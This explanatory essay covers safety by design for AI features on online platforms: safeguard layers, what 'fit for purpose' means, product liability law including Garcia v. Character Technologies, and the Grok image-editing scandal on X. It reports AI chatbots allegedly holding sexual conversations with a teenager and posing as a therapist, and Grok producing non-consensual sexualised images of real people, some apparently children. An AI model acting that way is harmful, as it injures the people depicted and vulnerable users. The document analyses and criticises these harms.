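# Safety by design for AI features on online platforms, and whether they must be fit for purpose before release

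## What is an AI feature, and what does it mean to make one safe by design?

An AI feature is a tool that runs on an AI model and forms part of a larger online service, such as a chatbot in a messaging app or a button that redraws a selfie as a cartoon. Many people who use one did not set out to use AI, but found it in an app they had opened to message a friend or look up a restaurant. Safety by design means finding and reducing a product's foreseeable harms while its makers are still planning and building it. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (usually just eSafety), has promoted the idea to technology companies since 2018, though engineers had worked on versions of it for much longer.

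Most AI features on today's platforms fall into four kinds. Image generators and filters create a picture from a written request or alter one that the user supplies. Chatbots hold conversations, and some of them, called companion chatbots, can sustain a human-like relationship with one person over many conversations. Summaries condense other material, such as search results or a long message thread, into a few sentences. Recommender systems choose and rank what each user sees next. They are older than the other three and usually sort existing posts and videos rather than create new ones. eSafety's guidance page *Generative AI* uses the word "generative" only for models that create new text, images, audio or video, not for those that only predict or classify.

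An AI feature can be closely integrated into a platform. Meta's image tool Imagine, for example, makes pictures from the text of a user's Facebook or Instagram post, inside the ordinary interface (Leerssen, 2024, *Embedded GenAI on Social Media*). The platform now helps to make pictures, where it used to only host other people's. Leerssen concludes that such a picture will often still count as content "provided by the user", the condition on which platforms escape most liability for what people post, because the user decides whether to publish it. But the platform still makes the design decisions about which model and settings to use and where to put the button.

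### The layers of an AI feature

When a fourteen-year-old types a question to the chatbot in a messaging app, the question passes through several layers before an answer appears, and the platform controls most of them.

The central part of an AI feature is the model, the trained software that turns an input into a reply or a picture. The platform may have built the model or may rent it from another company, and its maker will usually have trained it to refuse some requests. The platform adds a system prompt to the user's question, which is a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. It often adds data too, such as earlier messages, the user's age or a few search results. Classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories, may check the question, the answer or both so that the platform can block harmful content. The feature also has an interface,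 whose default settings determine whether the chatbot appears at the top of the contact list, whether it remembers last week's conversation and whether a child's account has it at all. The last part is the way outputs are shared. A reply may stay on one screen, or a user may be able to send it to a group of two hundred with a share button.

The layers around a model can change safety results a good deal. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) states that this small cybersecurity model passed 54.25% of safety tests with no system prompt. With the model itself unchanged, adding a system prompt raised the pass rate, and so did adding Llama Guard, a filter that checks both what users write and what the model answers.

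However, scores like these need careful interpretation. The main finding of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) is that a system prompt mostly changes how readily a model refuses, and has less effect on its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Stricter instructions can therefore raise a model's safety score while making it refuse more harmless questions, and a test made up only of harmful requests will not detect those refusals.

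A filter's effect is also easy to mistake for the model's own behaviour. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark that tracks the risks governments write into law, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00. Those scores came entirely from moderation software that blocked the prompts before they reached either model. Among models scored on their own behaviour, results ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The perfect scores are good evidence that the filter works, but they don't show a platform how the model will answer a prompt that gets past it.

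Filters can also become less accurate over time, even if nobody changes them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a classifier labels each prompt and response pair safe or unsafe, and the application passes or blocks the pair accordingly. How often those labels match the platform's own policy varies because what people type varies, for example when slang changes or a new group of users arrives.

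Several layers protect better than one only if they tend to fail on different occasions. Engineers call it a common mode failure when several systems fail in the same way at the same time, and McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, ask whether the concept could help judge the strength of AI guardrails. Language could be one source of such failures. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, the score of one model, Qwen3-235B, dropped by 0.07 on non-English prompts. If a platform's classifier was also trained mostly on English, a harmful request in Tagalog might get past both the model and the classifier.

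### Why a tested model can become an unsafe feature

McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, separate "upstream" safety, which concerns a model's general abilities, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a product in its place of use. Their example is a humanoid robot, whose dangers depend on where it works. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory it mainly endangers the workers who service it, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start. The researchers found it hard to assess safety apart from use even for simple components. One of them advised on an electric motor that a car maker could fit to a wheel or an axle, and covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose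 model has far more possible arrangements than a motor.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails, because the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. Likewise, a model cannot determine whether an essay question is somebody's homework. They allow exceptions, chiefly sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Sexual images of adults are a harder case, since a model cannot determine whether the person shown consented. Many developers block all nudity, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that tradeoff is worthwhile.

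A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that the claim is too broad because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting, and choosing between them takes skill. For AI features, the two positions are similar. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they say that their argument is weaker for accidents and other failures. But a platform often has information the model lacks, such as the user's age or whether a reply will be public, and any safeguard that depends on this information has to come from the platform or at least use its data.

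A maker can test a model well with single questions from imaginary adults and still learn little about the risks it poses to children, in public replies or in long private conversations. Children are the clearest example. A frank answer about fasting may suit an adult but seriously harm a thirteen-year-old with an eating disorder, and a model that receives only the question will give both the same answer. In public replies, the person harmed may not be the user. If anyone can summon a chatbot into a thread and ask it to comment on a stranger, a remark that would have been merely rude in private reaches the stranger and their followers. Private conversations can go on for weeks, and there may be no bystander to notice that one has gone wrong.

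### From machine guards to online services

Safety by design took its basic order of priorities from product and workplace engineering. Laughery and Wogalter, in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, list these priorities as design, guard, warn. The maker should first try to design the hazard out. If that is not feasible, the second choice is a guard that keeps people away from it. Warnings come third because people may not see, understand or obey them.

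Laughery and Wogalter's best example is a turkey fryer, a pot of hot oil on a tall three-legged gas burner. Children and dogs knock it over. The manual for one such fryer told owners to keep children and pets away, but a fourth leg, shorter legs or a ring around the base would have made it harder to tip. Similarly, front seats in most American cars recline almost flat, which makes the seat belt useless in a crash. Manufacturers deal with this by putting a warning in the manual, though they could limit the angle or fit a switch that stops the car from driving with the seat down. Laughery and Wogalter say one reason they haven't is that they believe customers want the recline. Platforms make a similar choice when they warn users in small print that a chatbot can make mistakes instead of changing its design.

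European machinery law makes this order mandatory. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) requires manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as possible, then protect people against the remaining risks, then inform users of any that are still left, "in the order given". Manufacturers must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The 2023 regulation that replaces the directive keeps the same three steps, according to the text reproduced on the compliance site Certifico.

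Safety by design also means addressing hazards early. Manuele (2008), in *Prevention through Design (PtD)*, traces an American movement to the early 1990s, when safety professionals who studied workplace injury reports saw that causes in the design had received too little attention. The US public health agency CDC explains in *Hierarchy of Controls* that removing a hazard may be the simplest and cheapest option while people are still developing a process, but can be very hard once the process is running.

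The analogy between machine safety and AI is imperfect. A fence around a machine is either in place or not, whereas a classifier stops only some of what it should stop. The ability that makes a generative model useful is also often what makes it dangerous, so there may be no separate hazard to remove. The ranking of safety measures carries over best, with removing a hazard first, guarding against it second and warning about it last. So does the suspicion of anyone who goes straight to a warning without trying the other two.

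Privacy by design is a closer precedent. It asks companies to build privacy into a product from the start, with protective settings on by default. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a body for people who handle abuse on platforms, credits the original principles to a Canadian privacy regulator and names them in *SbD* among the models for its own safety advice.

eSafety began its research and consultation in 2018, with large technology companies and start-ups and also with charities, parents and young people. Its guidance, *Safety by Design*, makes user safety a third pillar of product development beside privacy and security, and rests on three principles. Service provider responsibility means that the burden of safety should "never fall solely upon the user": a company should name the people accountable for safety, and write down an assessment of the harms its product could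 enable. User empowerment and autonomy covers the tools people use to protect themselves, which should start at their most protective settings. Transparency and accountability asks companies to publish what they know about abuse on their services and about how well their countermeasures work.

The most important instruction for new AI features in eSafety's principles appears under user empowerment. Companies should evaluate every design feature to make sure they have mitigated its risks before release, particularly for users with distinct characteristics and capabilities. eSafety does not specify there how much mitigation is enough, which leaves open what makes a feature fit for purpose. The principles are also not binding by themselves.

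In 2023 eSafety applied these principles to generative AI in a position statement. Its investigators had just received their first reports of students using the technology to make sexual images of other students. *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, the release announcing the statement, lists measures much more specific than the general principles, including age-appropriate design backed by robust age checks, red-teaming before deployment (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system behave harmfully), stress tests by diverse teams, real-time support and reporting for users, and external audits. eSafety holds responsible both the companies that train models and the "downstream services" that build them in, meaning the platforms.

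These too were recommendations, but eSafety has since carried safety by design into many of Australia's binding industry codes and standards, as it reports in a submission on the *Harnessing data and digital technology interim report*. In the same submission, eSafety reports that 42% of children aged 10 to 17 living in Australia had used generative AI.

### Design and moderation

Platforms' older way of dealing with harm is content moderation, which TSPA defines as reviewing content after its creation. Suppose a messaging app adds a tool that turns a photo and a typed description into a sticker, and a student makes a humiliating sticker of a classmate and posts it in the class group chat. With moderation alone, somebody reports the sticker and a moderator deletes it that evening. By then, thirty people have seen it and several have saved a copy.

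Before launching a tool that makes stickers from a photo and a written prompt, a team that designs for safety asks what a bored fifteen-year-old will do with it. The team might restrict the tool to live pictures of the user's own face, which removes most of the hazard but also prevents people from making stickers of family and friends. If that is too restrictive, the team can add a guard, such as a classifier that checks each finished sticker for sexual or degrading content before anyone can send it. A reminder to be kind is the cheapest option but also the weakest. The team can also put a report button on the sticker itself, so that a moderator immediately sees the photo and words that produced it.

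That button is part of the design and exists to support moderation, so the two overlap more than the slogans suggest. Several of the steps under eSafety's first principle concern reporting channels, community rules and contact with the police. TSPA says explicitly that safety by design includes reducing harm and giving people redress afterwards, and that it does not aim to prevent every harm. eSafety objects to relying on the clean-up alone, which Commissioner Julie Inman Grant called "a huge game of whack-a-troll" when she launched the 2023 statement.

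A platform must rely more on an AI feature's design to prevent harm where it cannot see what users share. On a public feed, moderators can search for a harmful sticker and take down the copies. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the participants can read the messages, so the platform learns of the sticker only if one of them reports it.

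## What does "fit for purpose" mean for a general-purpose tool?

eSafety's principles leave open how much risk may remain when a platform releases a feature. A common answer is that the feature should be "fit for purpose". That sounds like a single standard, but it combines three claims: that the feature works, that it is safe, and that it suits the people who will use it. A feature can meet any one of these and fail the other two.

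A companion chatbot in an app full of twelve-year-olds might play a jealous lover convincingly for months. It would work exactly as its makers intended, but it would be neither safe nor suitable for those children. A sticker maker whose filters are so strict that it returns the same cat sticker for almost every request is safe, but it doesn't work and suits nobody. A feature that describes photos aloud might suit blind users very well because the company designed it with them, around the way they hold their phones and the questions they ask. But if it misreads the dose on one medicine box in twenty, it doesn't work well enough for that job and could poison someone.

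A company that calls its feature fit for purpose may have tested only one of the three. Under a fuller definition, a feature is fit for purpose if it can do what the platform offers it for, and what users will foreseeably use it for, reliably enough and without unacceptable harm. How reliable it must be depends on the stakes, since a clumsy line in a birthday poem matters less than a wrong dose of medicine. The definition also covers suitability, because what counts as unacceptable harm depends on the user and is different for a child. A company, a regulator or a court still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

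### Does it work?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that policymakers and scholars often debate whether AI systems are fair, explainable or open to misuse while assuming that the systems work. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its costs, so it "does not deserve its spot on the market".

Their evidence comes from a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. They kept the 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, and sorted them by cause. Some tools were meant to do something impossible, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others might have worked, but their makers built them badly. For example, Idaho limited people's disability assistance with a formula whose makers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors. Some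 failures appear only once the public starts using a product. One user who searched Google for what to do during a seizure got advice on what not to do. Sometimes the seller misleads the buyer. The American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's face recognition tool wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the tool's confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, although its promotional material had used 80% or 85%.

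A collection of reported failures can show how AI goes wrong, but not how often. These cases also all predate ChatGPT, and many involve narrow systems that scored or matched people. Today's general-purpose models write competent letters, translate well and produce working software, so it would be wrong to assume that a new AI feature probably doesn't work. Raji and colleagues also thought that people who feared language models would produce realistic fakes paid too little attention to what the models could not do. Many of the worst harms now come from tools that work well. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported hearing about the effects of sexualised AI deepfakes of women and girls.

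The strongest part of the argument is its demand for evidence about the particular job. A general-purpose model is good at some tasks and bad at others, so a platform has to check whether it works for each use that matters. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a case for stricter law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that one reason was the chatbot's failure to reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional in conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A chatbot can fail at this and still be excellent at chemistry homework. Raji and colleagues' simple calculation therefore seldom rules out a whole general-purpose tool, though it can rule out one of its uses.

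### What consumer law promises

One reason to ask whether AI works is that long-established law covers products that don't. Raji and colleagues write, "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." But most of that law developed around things that people buy.

In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, meaning the standard a reasonable person would expect given its description, its price and other relevant circumstances. Quality includes safety and fitness for all the purposes for which traders usually supply content of that kind. Consumers also have a separate right to content that is fit for a particular purpose. If a customer tells a seller that she needs a translation app for hospital appointments, and reasonably relies on the seller's judgement, the app must be fit for that purpose.

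These rights generally cover only digital content that somebody has paid for and some content that comes free with a paid purchase, so a free chatbot in a free messaging app normally falls outside them. A narrower rule on damage to a user's device or files can apply to free content, but it doesn't help a user who has followed bad advice.

The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive goes further because it also covers people who provide personal data instead of money, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the service or meet legal duties. The service must be fit for the purposes people normally use such services for, and must perform as consumers can reasonably expect given the trader's advertising. Someone using a free chatbot in Lyon may therefore have a right to a working service that someone using the same chatbot in Leeds lacks. The main remedies are having the fault fixed or ending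 the contract. The directive leaves compensation for injury to national law.

American law has two similar implied warranties, which are promises the law adds to a sale whether or not the seller makes them. As Raji and colleagues explain, the warranty of merchantability requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes. The warranty of fitness for a particular purpose applies when the seller knows what the buyer wants the goods for and the buyer relies on the seller's skill. Both apply to sales of goods, so they are an awkward match for a free feature that runs on a company's servers, and sellers can often disclaim them by offering a product "as is". Even a successful claim brings damages limited roughly to the value of the sale, so someone who used the feature for free would recover almost nothing.

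The rules on misleading claims are more useful to people who haven't paid. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims without proving that the company meant to deceive. This includes implied claims, such as a design that suggests an ability the product lacks. But the agency's power to act is not a right that an injured user can enforce.

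### Who pays when a defect hurts someone

Product liability law deals with injury more directly. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, and the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness or have bought the product. But Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States, partly because courts associated the doctrine with tangible things.

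The EU has now legislated on part of that problem. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, updates and AI in products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, as the law firm Weightmans explains in *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the group it is meant for. The directive covers free products if a company supplies them commercially. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots because they seldom injure anyone physically. The new rules include presumptions of liability and measures on disclosing evidence, according to the law firm CMS in *Product Liability reform*. These could help a parent who cannot inspect a chatbot's system prompt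 or safety tests.

But the directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the contents of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is information, like the text of a book, or a malfunction of the software that produced it.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida faced a version of this problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion chatbot app Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had romantic and sexual conversations over several months with chatbots that imitated fictional characters, and that he exchanged messages with one of them moments before his death. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product,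 and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims.

In May 2025 the judge let the case go ahead. The judge noted that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and separated Garcia's complaints about what the chatbots said from her complaints about how the company had designed the app. Her design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms, including dots that imitated typing. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from design defects like these, and was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. On the separate negligence claim, the judge found that the defendants owed a duty of care because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk they could control.

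At that stage the judge had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that a defect caused the death. Nobody proved either claim later, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expect its technology to remain in use under licence, with Disney starting the bidding at $20 million.

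Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling will influence other cases. *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), from the legal guide publisher Chambers, says the ruling confirms that courts are extending an approach they developed for social media to AI systems. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that early victories like this one may offer plaintiffs "false hope", though he also considers the possibility that such lawsuits could destroy the AI industry.

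The split between design and content may also be harder to maintain for a chatbot than for a car. A chatbot's habit of writing "Mmmmmm" is a design choice, but it reaches the user as words. Courts ask whether an AI system's output functions like a tangible product, but Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that they have not explained why tangibility should matter, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026). Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), which presents work by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, notes that one state classified an online gambling app as a product while another decided that the same app was not one.

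Duffourc also argues that the usual tests for a defect suit AI badly, because AI products show "behavior" where older products have fixed conditions. An engineer can find the defect in a kettle by taking it apart, but a chatbot may answer a question well nine hundred times and dangerously once, and its maker can't rule out the dangerous answer. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, whose work Raji and colleagues discuss, suggests borrowing from car law. Crashes are inevitable, so courts ask whether a car's design made the injuries worse than necessary. Courts applying this approach to a chatbot would accept some bad replies and ask whether the design limited the damage, for instance by ending a role-play once a user mentions suicide.

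Social media companies have meanwhile lost jury trials over the design of their services. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood and suffered from depression and anxiety. Half of the award was punitive, and Meta's share was 70% and Google's 30%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate child safety case (TheWrap, *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*).

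In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The jury found the companies negligent, which is a finding about how they behaved. A plaintiff can win on negligence without a court deciding that an app is a product, so the verdict doesn't resolve the question *Garcia* raised, though it gives platforms a strong reason to examine their designs.

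Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 still limits strict product liability to goods and electricity, which leaves out software supplied only online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, calls the act "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). In October 2026 it proposed a new definition of "product" that would include software, AI systems and the design features of social media and other online platforms. Its project page, *Product liability*, also lists a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm and a presumption of defect, which the maker could rebut, when evidence is exceptionally hard to get. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so any change in the law is still some way off. Northern Ireland is an exception because, according to CMS, it is due to adopt the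 EU directive by 9 December 2026.

Until then, injured people in the rest of the United Kingdom depend mostly on the law of negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has consulted on how that law applies to AI. For false statements by chatbots, the main possible claims are negligent misstatement and defamation, according to the technology law society SCL in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. A platform that rents its model may also carry most of the risk. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems.

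### Which purpose?

Nearly all of these rules depend on what a product is for, or what people can expect of it. That is easy to define for a kettle, but in one afternoon a single person might ask a messaging app's chatbot to plan a party, explain a landlord's letter and suggest what a lump on the neck could be. Raji and colleagues found fitness hard to define even for narrower systems. Intended use is an incomplete test because some intended uses are impossible. A vendor's specifications may not fully capture the problem, and testing against "stakeholder expectations" would bring in almost every ethical question about AI.

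The simplest approach is to judge a feature by the purpose its maker states. This gives the company a clear target and testers something to measure. But it also lets the company choose what its feature is tested for. A maker can call a companion chatbot "entertainment" and say it is no substitute for a therapist, and nobody will then test how it responds to a desperate user. Or a maker can offer help with "anything", which no set of tests could cover.

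Marketing and placement are better evidence of what people have reason to expect. According to Garcia's complaint, Character.AI was rated as suitable for children of twelve and over until August 2024, and one of the characters her son talked to presented itself as a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy). A disclaimer in small print would not have cancelled those signals. Placement can be just as persuasive, because a chatbot at the top of a teenager's contact list looks like something to talk to, whatever its terms of service state. But this approach misses uses that nobody promoted. People will type their troubles into an empty text box even when there is little to suggest that it is meant for that.

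Foreseeable use covers those too. European machinery law has long required manufacturers to plan for predictable human behaviour, and platforms can predict it more easily than most manufacturers because they can study what people ask during a trial. They should also expect children to use their AI features. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite a Common Sense Media survey in which 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used or interacted with AI, 24% of them daily.

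Almost any use of a general-purpose tool is foreseeable with enough thought, so a duty to perform well at every foreseeable use would be impossible to meet. The test becomes workable if a platform can give priority to uses that are common or could do serious harm, and if, as the judge required in *Garcia*, it is answerable only for risks it can control. For example, a chatbot's maker can plan for users who mention suicide, but the chatbot cannot detect that a polite email is part of a fraud.

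The standard should also depend on whether the platform offered the assistant for that use. Suppose a supermarket adds a recipe assistant to its shopping app. The assistant has to be good at recipes, and if the supermarket says it can handle allergies, it has to be very good at those. It doesn't have to be good at tax advice, and can decline to give it. If a customer tells it that she has stopped eating and wants to disappear, it should recognise the danger, stop suggesting low-calorie dinners and tell her where to find help, though nobody should expect it to provide therapy. With enough customers, such a conversation is bound to happen, so the assistant isn't fit for purpose until it can handle one, even though the supermarket never offered it for that use.

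## How can image generators and filters be made safe before launch?

Image tools can harm a person who appears in a picture without having agreed to it, such as a student whose classmate turns her holiday photo into a nude. They can also harm the user, who might slim and smooth her own face every day until she dislikes how it looks unfiltered. The central problem in the first case is consent, which software cannot detect by examining a picture. In the second case the user has consented, so the argument for restricting the tool depends on her age and on evidence that the filter harms her.

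### From training data to labels

Developers can begin protecting the people shown in images when they choose a model's training data. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) sets out nine principles for preventing child sexual abuse, covering how companies develop, release and maintain their models. Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, wrote them with All Tech Is Human and companies including Hugging Face and Stability AI. The first principle is to keep abuse material out of training data. That may not be enough, because some models can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary photos of children may be able to produce abuse imagery even if its training data contained none. Thorn therefore asks developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult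 sexual content.

However, careful training cannot remove everyday knowledge. A model that has learned what people and beaches look like can put a stranger in a bikini. A platform that rents its model also has little control over how it was trained.

The next safeguard checks the request and any photo that comes with it. One classifier can screen the text, and another can estimate whether the photo shows a real person and whether that person looks like a child. Neither can establish whether the person agreed to the edit. But the platform often knows which account posted the photo, so it can limit editing to users' own pictures or ask the poster first. These checks address consent more directly than the other safeguards. They still fail if the poster isn't the person shown, and they don't cover photos from outside the platform.

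A check on the finished picture can catch a sexual image that came from an innocent-sounding request. It will also make mistakes, since age can only be estimated from appearance and a swimwear advert can look much like an abusive edit. Even small error rates matter at scale, because a classifier that caught 99% of three million harmful pictures would still miss 30,000.

Platforms can also limit who uses the tool by checking ages or requiring a paid account. This can keep children away from it and make abusers easier to trace, but it doesn't change what the tool can generate for people who have access.

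A platform can reduce the harm a generated picture does by showing it only to the person who asked for it, refusing to publish it under somebody else's post, and alerting the person whose photo it came from. None of these measures prevents someone from making the picture and keeping it.

Finally, Thorn asks developers to embed signals, such as invisible watermarks, that identify a picture as AI-made. These signals are most useful to investigators, who have to find real children in danger among a growing number of generated images. They also help viewers recognize fakes. They help the person depicted much less, because a fake nude is humiliating even when classmates know it is fake.

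Thorn also wants developers to stress-test models throughout development, within the legal limits on creating such images, and to test again after any update that increases the risk.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned the social network X at the time. In summer 2025, xAI gave Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Euronews (2026). In late December, it added Grok's image editor to X. Any user could press on any public picture and have Grok change it. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that X neither notified the person who had posted the picture nor let them opt out. Users could also tag Grok's account beneath a post and ask for a change, and the account would publish the result in the thread.

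Grok let strangers target people through their own posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else's post. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. In several cases, a teenager had posted a photo of herself with a harmless request, such as to show her as a ballerina, and other users replied asking for sexual or degrading versions, which Grok produced.

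On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

X's first public response put the responsibility on users. In a statement quoted by ThePrint, X said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that journalists who sent questions at first received only the reply "legacy media lies".

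Grok's image features were first restricted on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), when its account began replying to users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The features had been free on X, with daily limits, and stayed free in the separate Grok app, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted. The British prime minister's office said the change merely turned making unlawful images into "a premium service", in a statement carried by Citizen Digital's *Grok limits AI image editing to paid users after nudes backlash*.

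On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also said it would block such images where they were illegal. Sherwood News reported that Musk wrote the same day that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok: "Literally zero". The next morning the Associated Press found that free users could still edit pictures on X through the "Edit image" button. A free account in California could still generate people in bikinis.

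The restrictions had an effect on X. About half of the images in Bouchaud's December sample showed people in minimal clothing, and by 13–14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X announced its clothing rule only late on the 14th, so the paywall or unannounced changes probably caused much of the fall. Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit pictures, including full nudity.

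Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would dress women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid and late January, telling it that the people in their photos had not consented. Grok still made sexualised images in many cases, and called a request inappropriate in only seven. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Grok's website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women months later, and that they disappeared after journalists asked about them.

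The European Commission, eSafety and Britain's Ofcom all took action over Grok, and the EU later banned nudification tools. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. This was the company's first lawsuit against a user, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and its affiliates under consumer protection law over sexualized images. Virginia's attorney general argued in the complaint that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) printed the response from SpaceX's AI subsidiary. The company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither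 it nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place on X or in Grok. It said people had made such images by deliberately breaking its terms and "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly tightened those safeguards. It also said that classifiers screen every prompt and output, and that it reports offenders to the police. The courts have not yet ruled on either state's claims.

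### How many images?

The most widely quoted estimate is that Grok generated three million sexualised images in eleven days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January. It sorted them with an AI tool and reviewed images by hand, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

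The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images (65%), including 101 of children, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH multiplied each share by the total number of images and estimated that there were 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

With a sample this large, the margin of error on the first estimate is only about 30,000 either way, at the 95% confidence level. The second estimate is based on 101 pictures, so its range is proportionally much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. These margins account for chance in sampling, but not for pictures that CCDH put in the wrong category.

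The definition of a sexualised image matters more to CCDH's estimate of three million than the margin of error does. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, but also of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photos, so it could not determine which images were edits, whether the people shown had consented or whether a photo was already sexualised. The total is not a count of victims, because it would include a woman who asked for a picture of herself in a bikini.

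In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, CCDH's spokesperson said the 23,000 images "appear to depict children", which is the right wording for a judgement made from appearance. Musk could deny knowing of any "naked" underage images while CCDH estimated thousands of sexualised ones, partly because an image of a child in a bikini would count as sexualised but not naked.

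The New York Times separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, making up at least 41% of everything it posted in that time. The Times ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find women and another to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It counted only women and chose a conservative threshold, so one would expect a lower figure.

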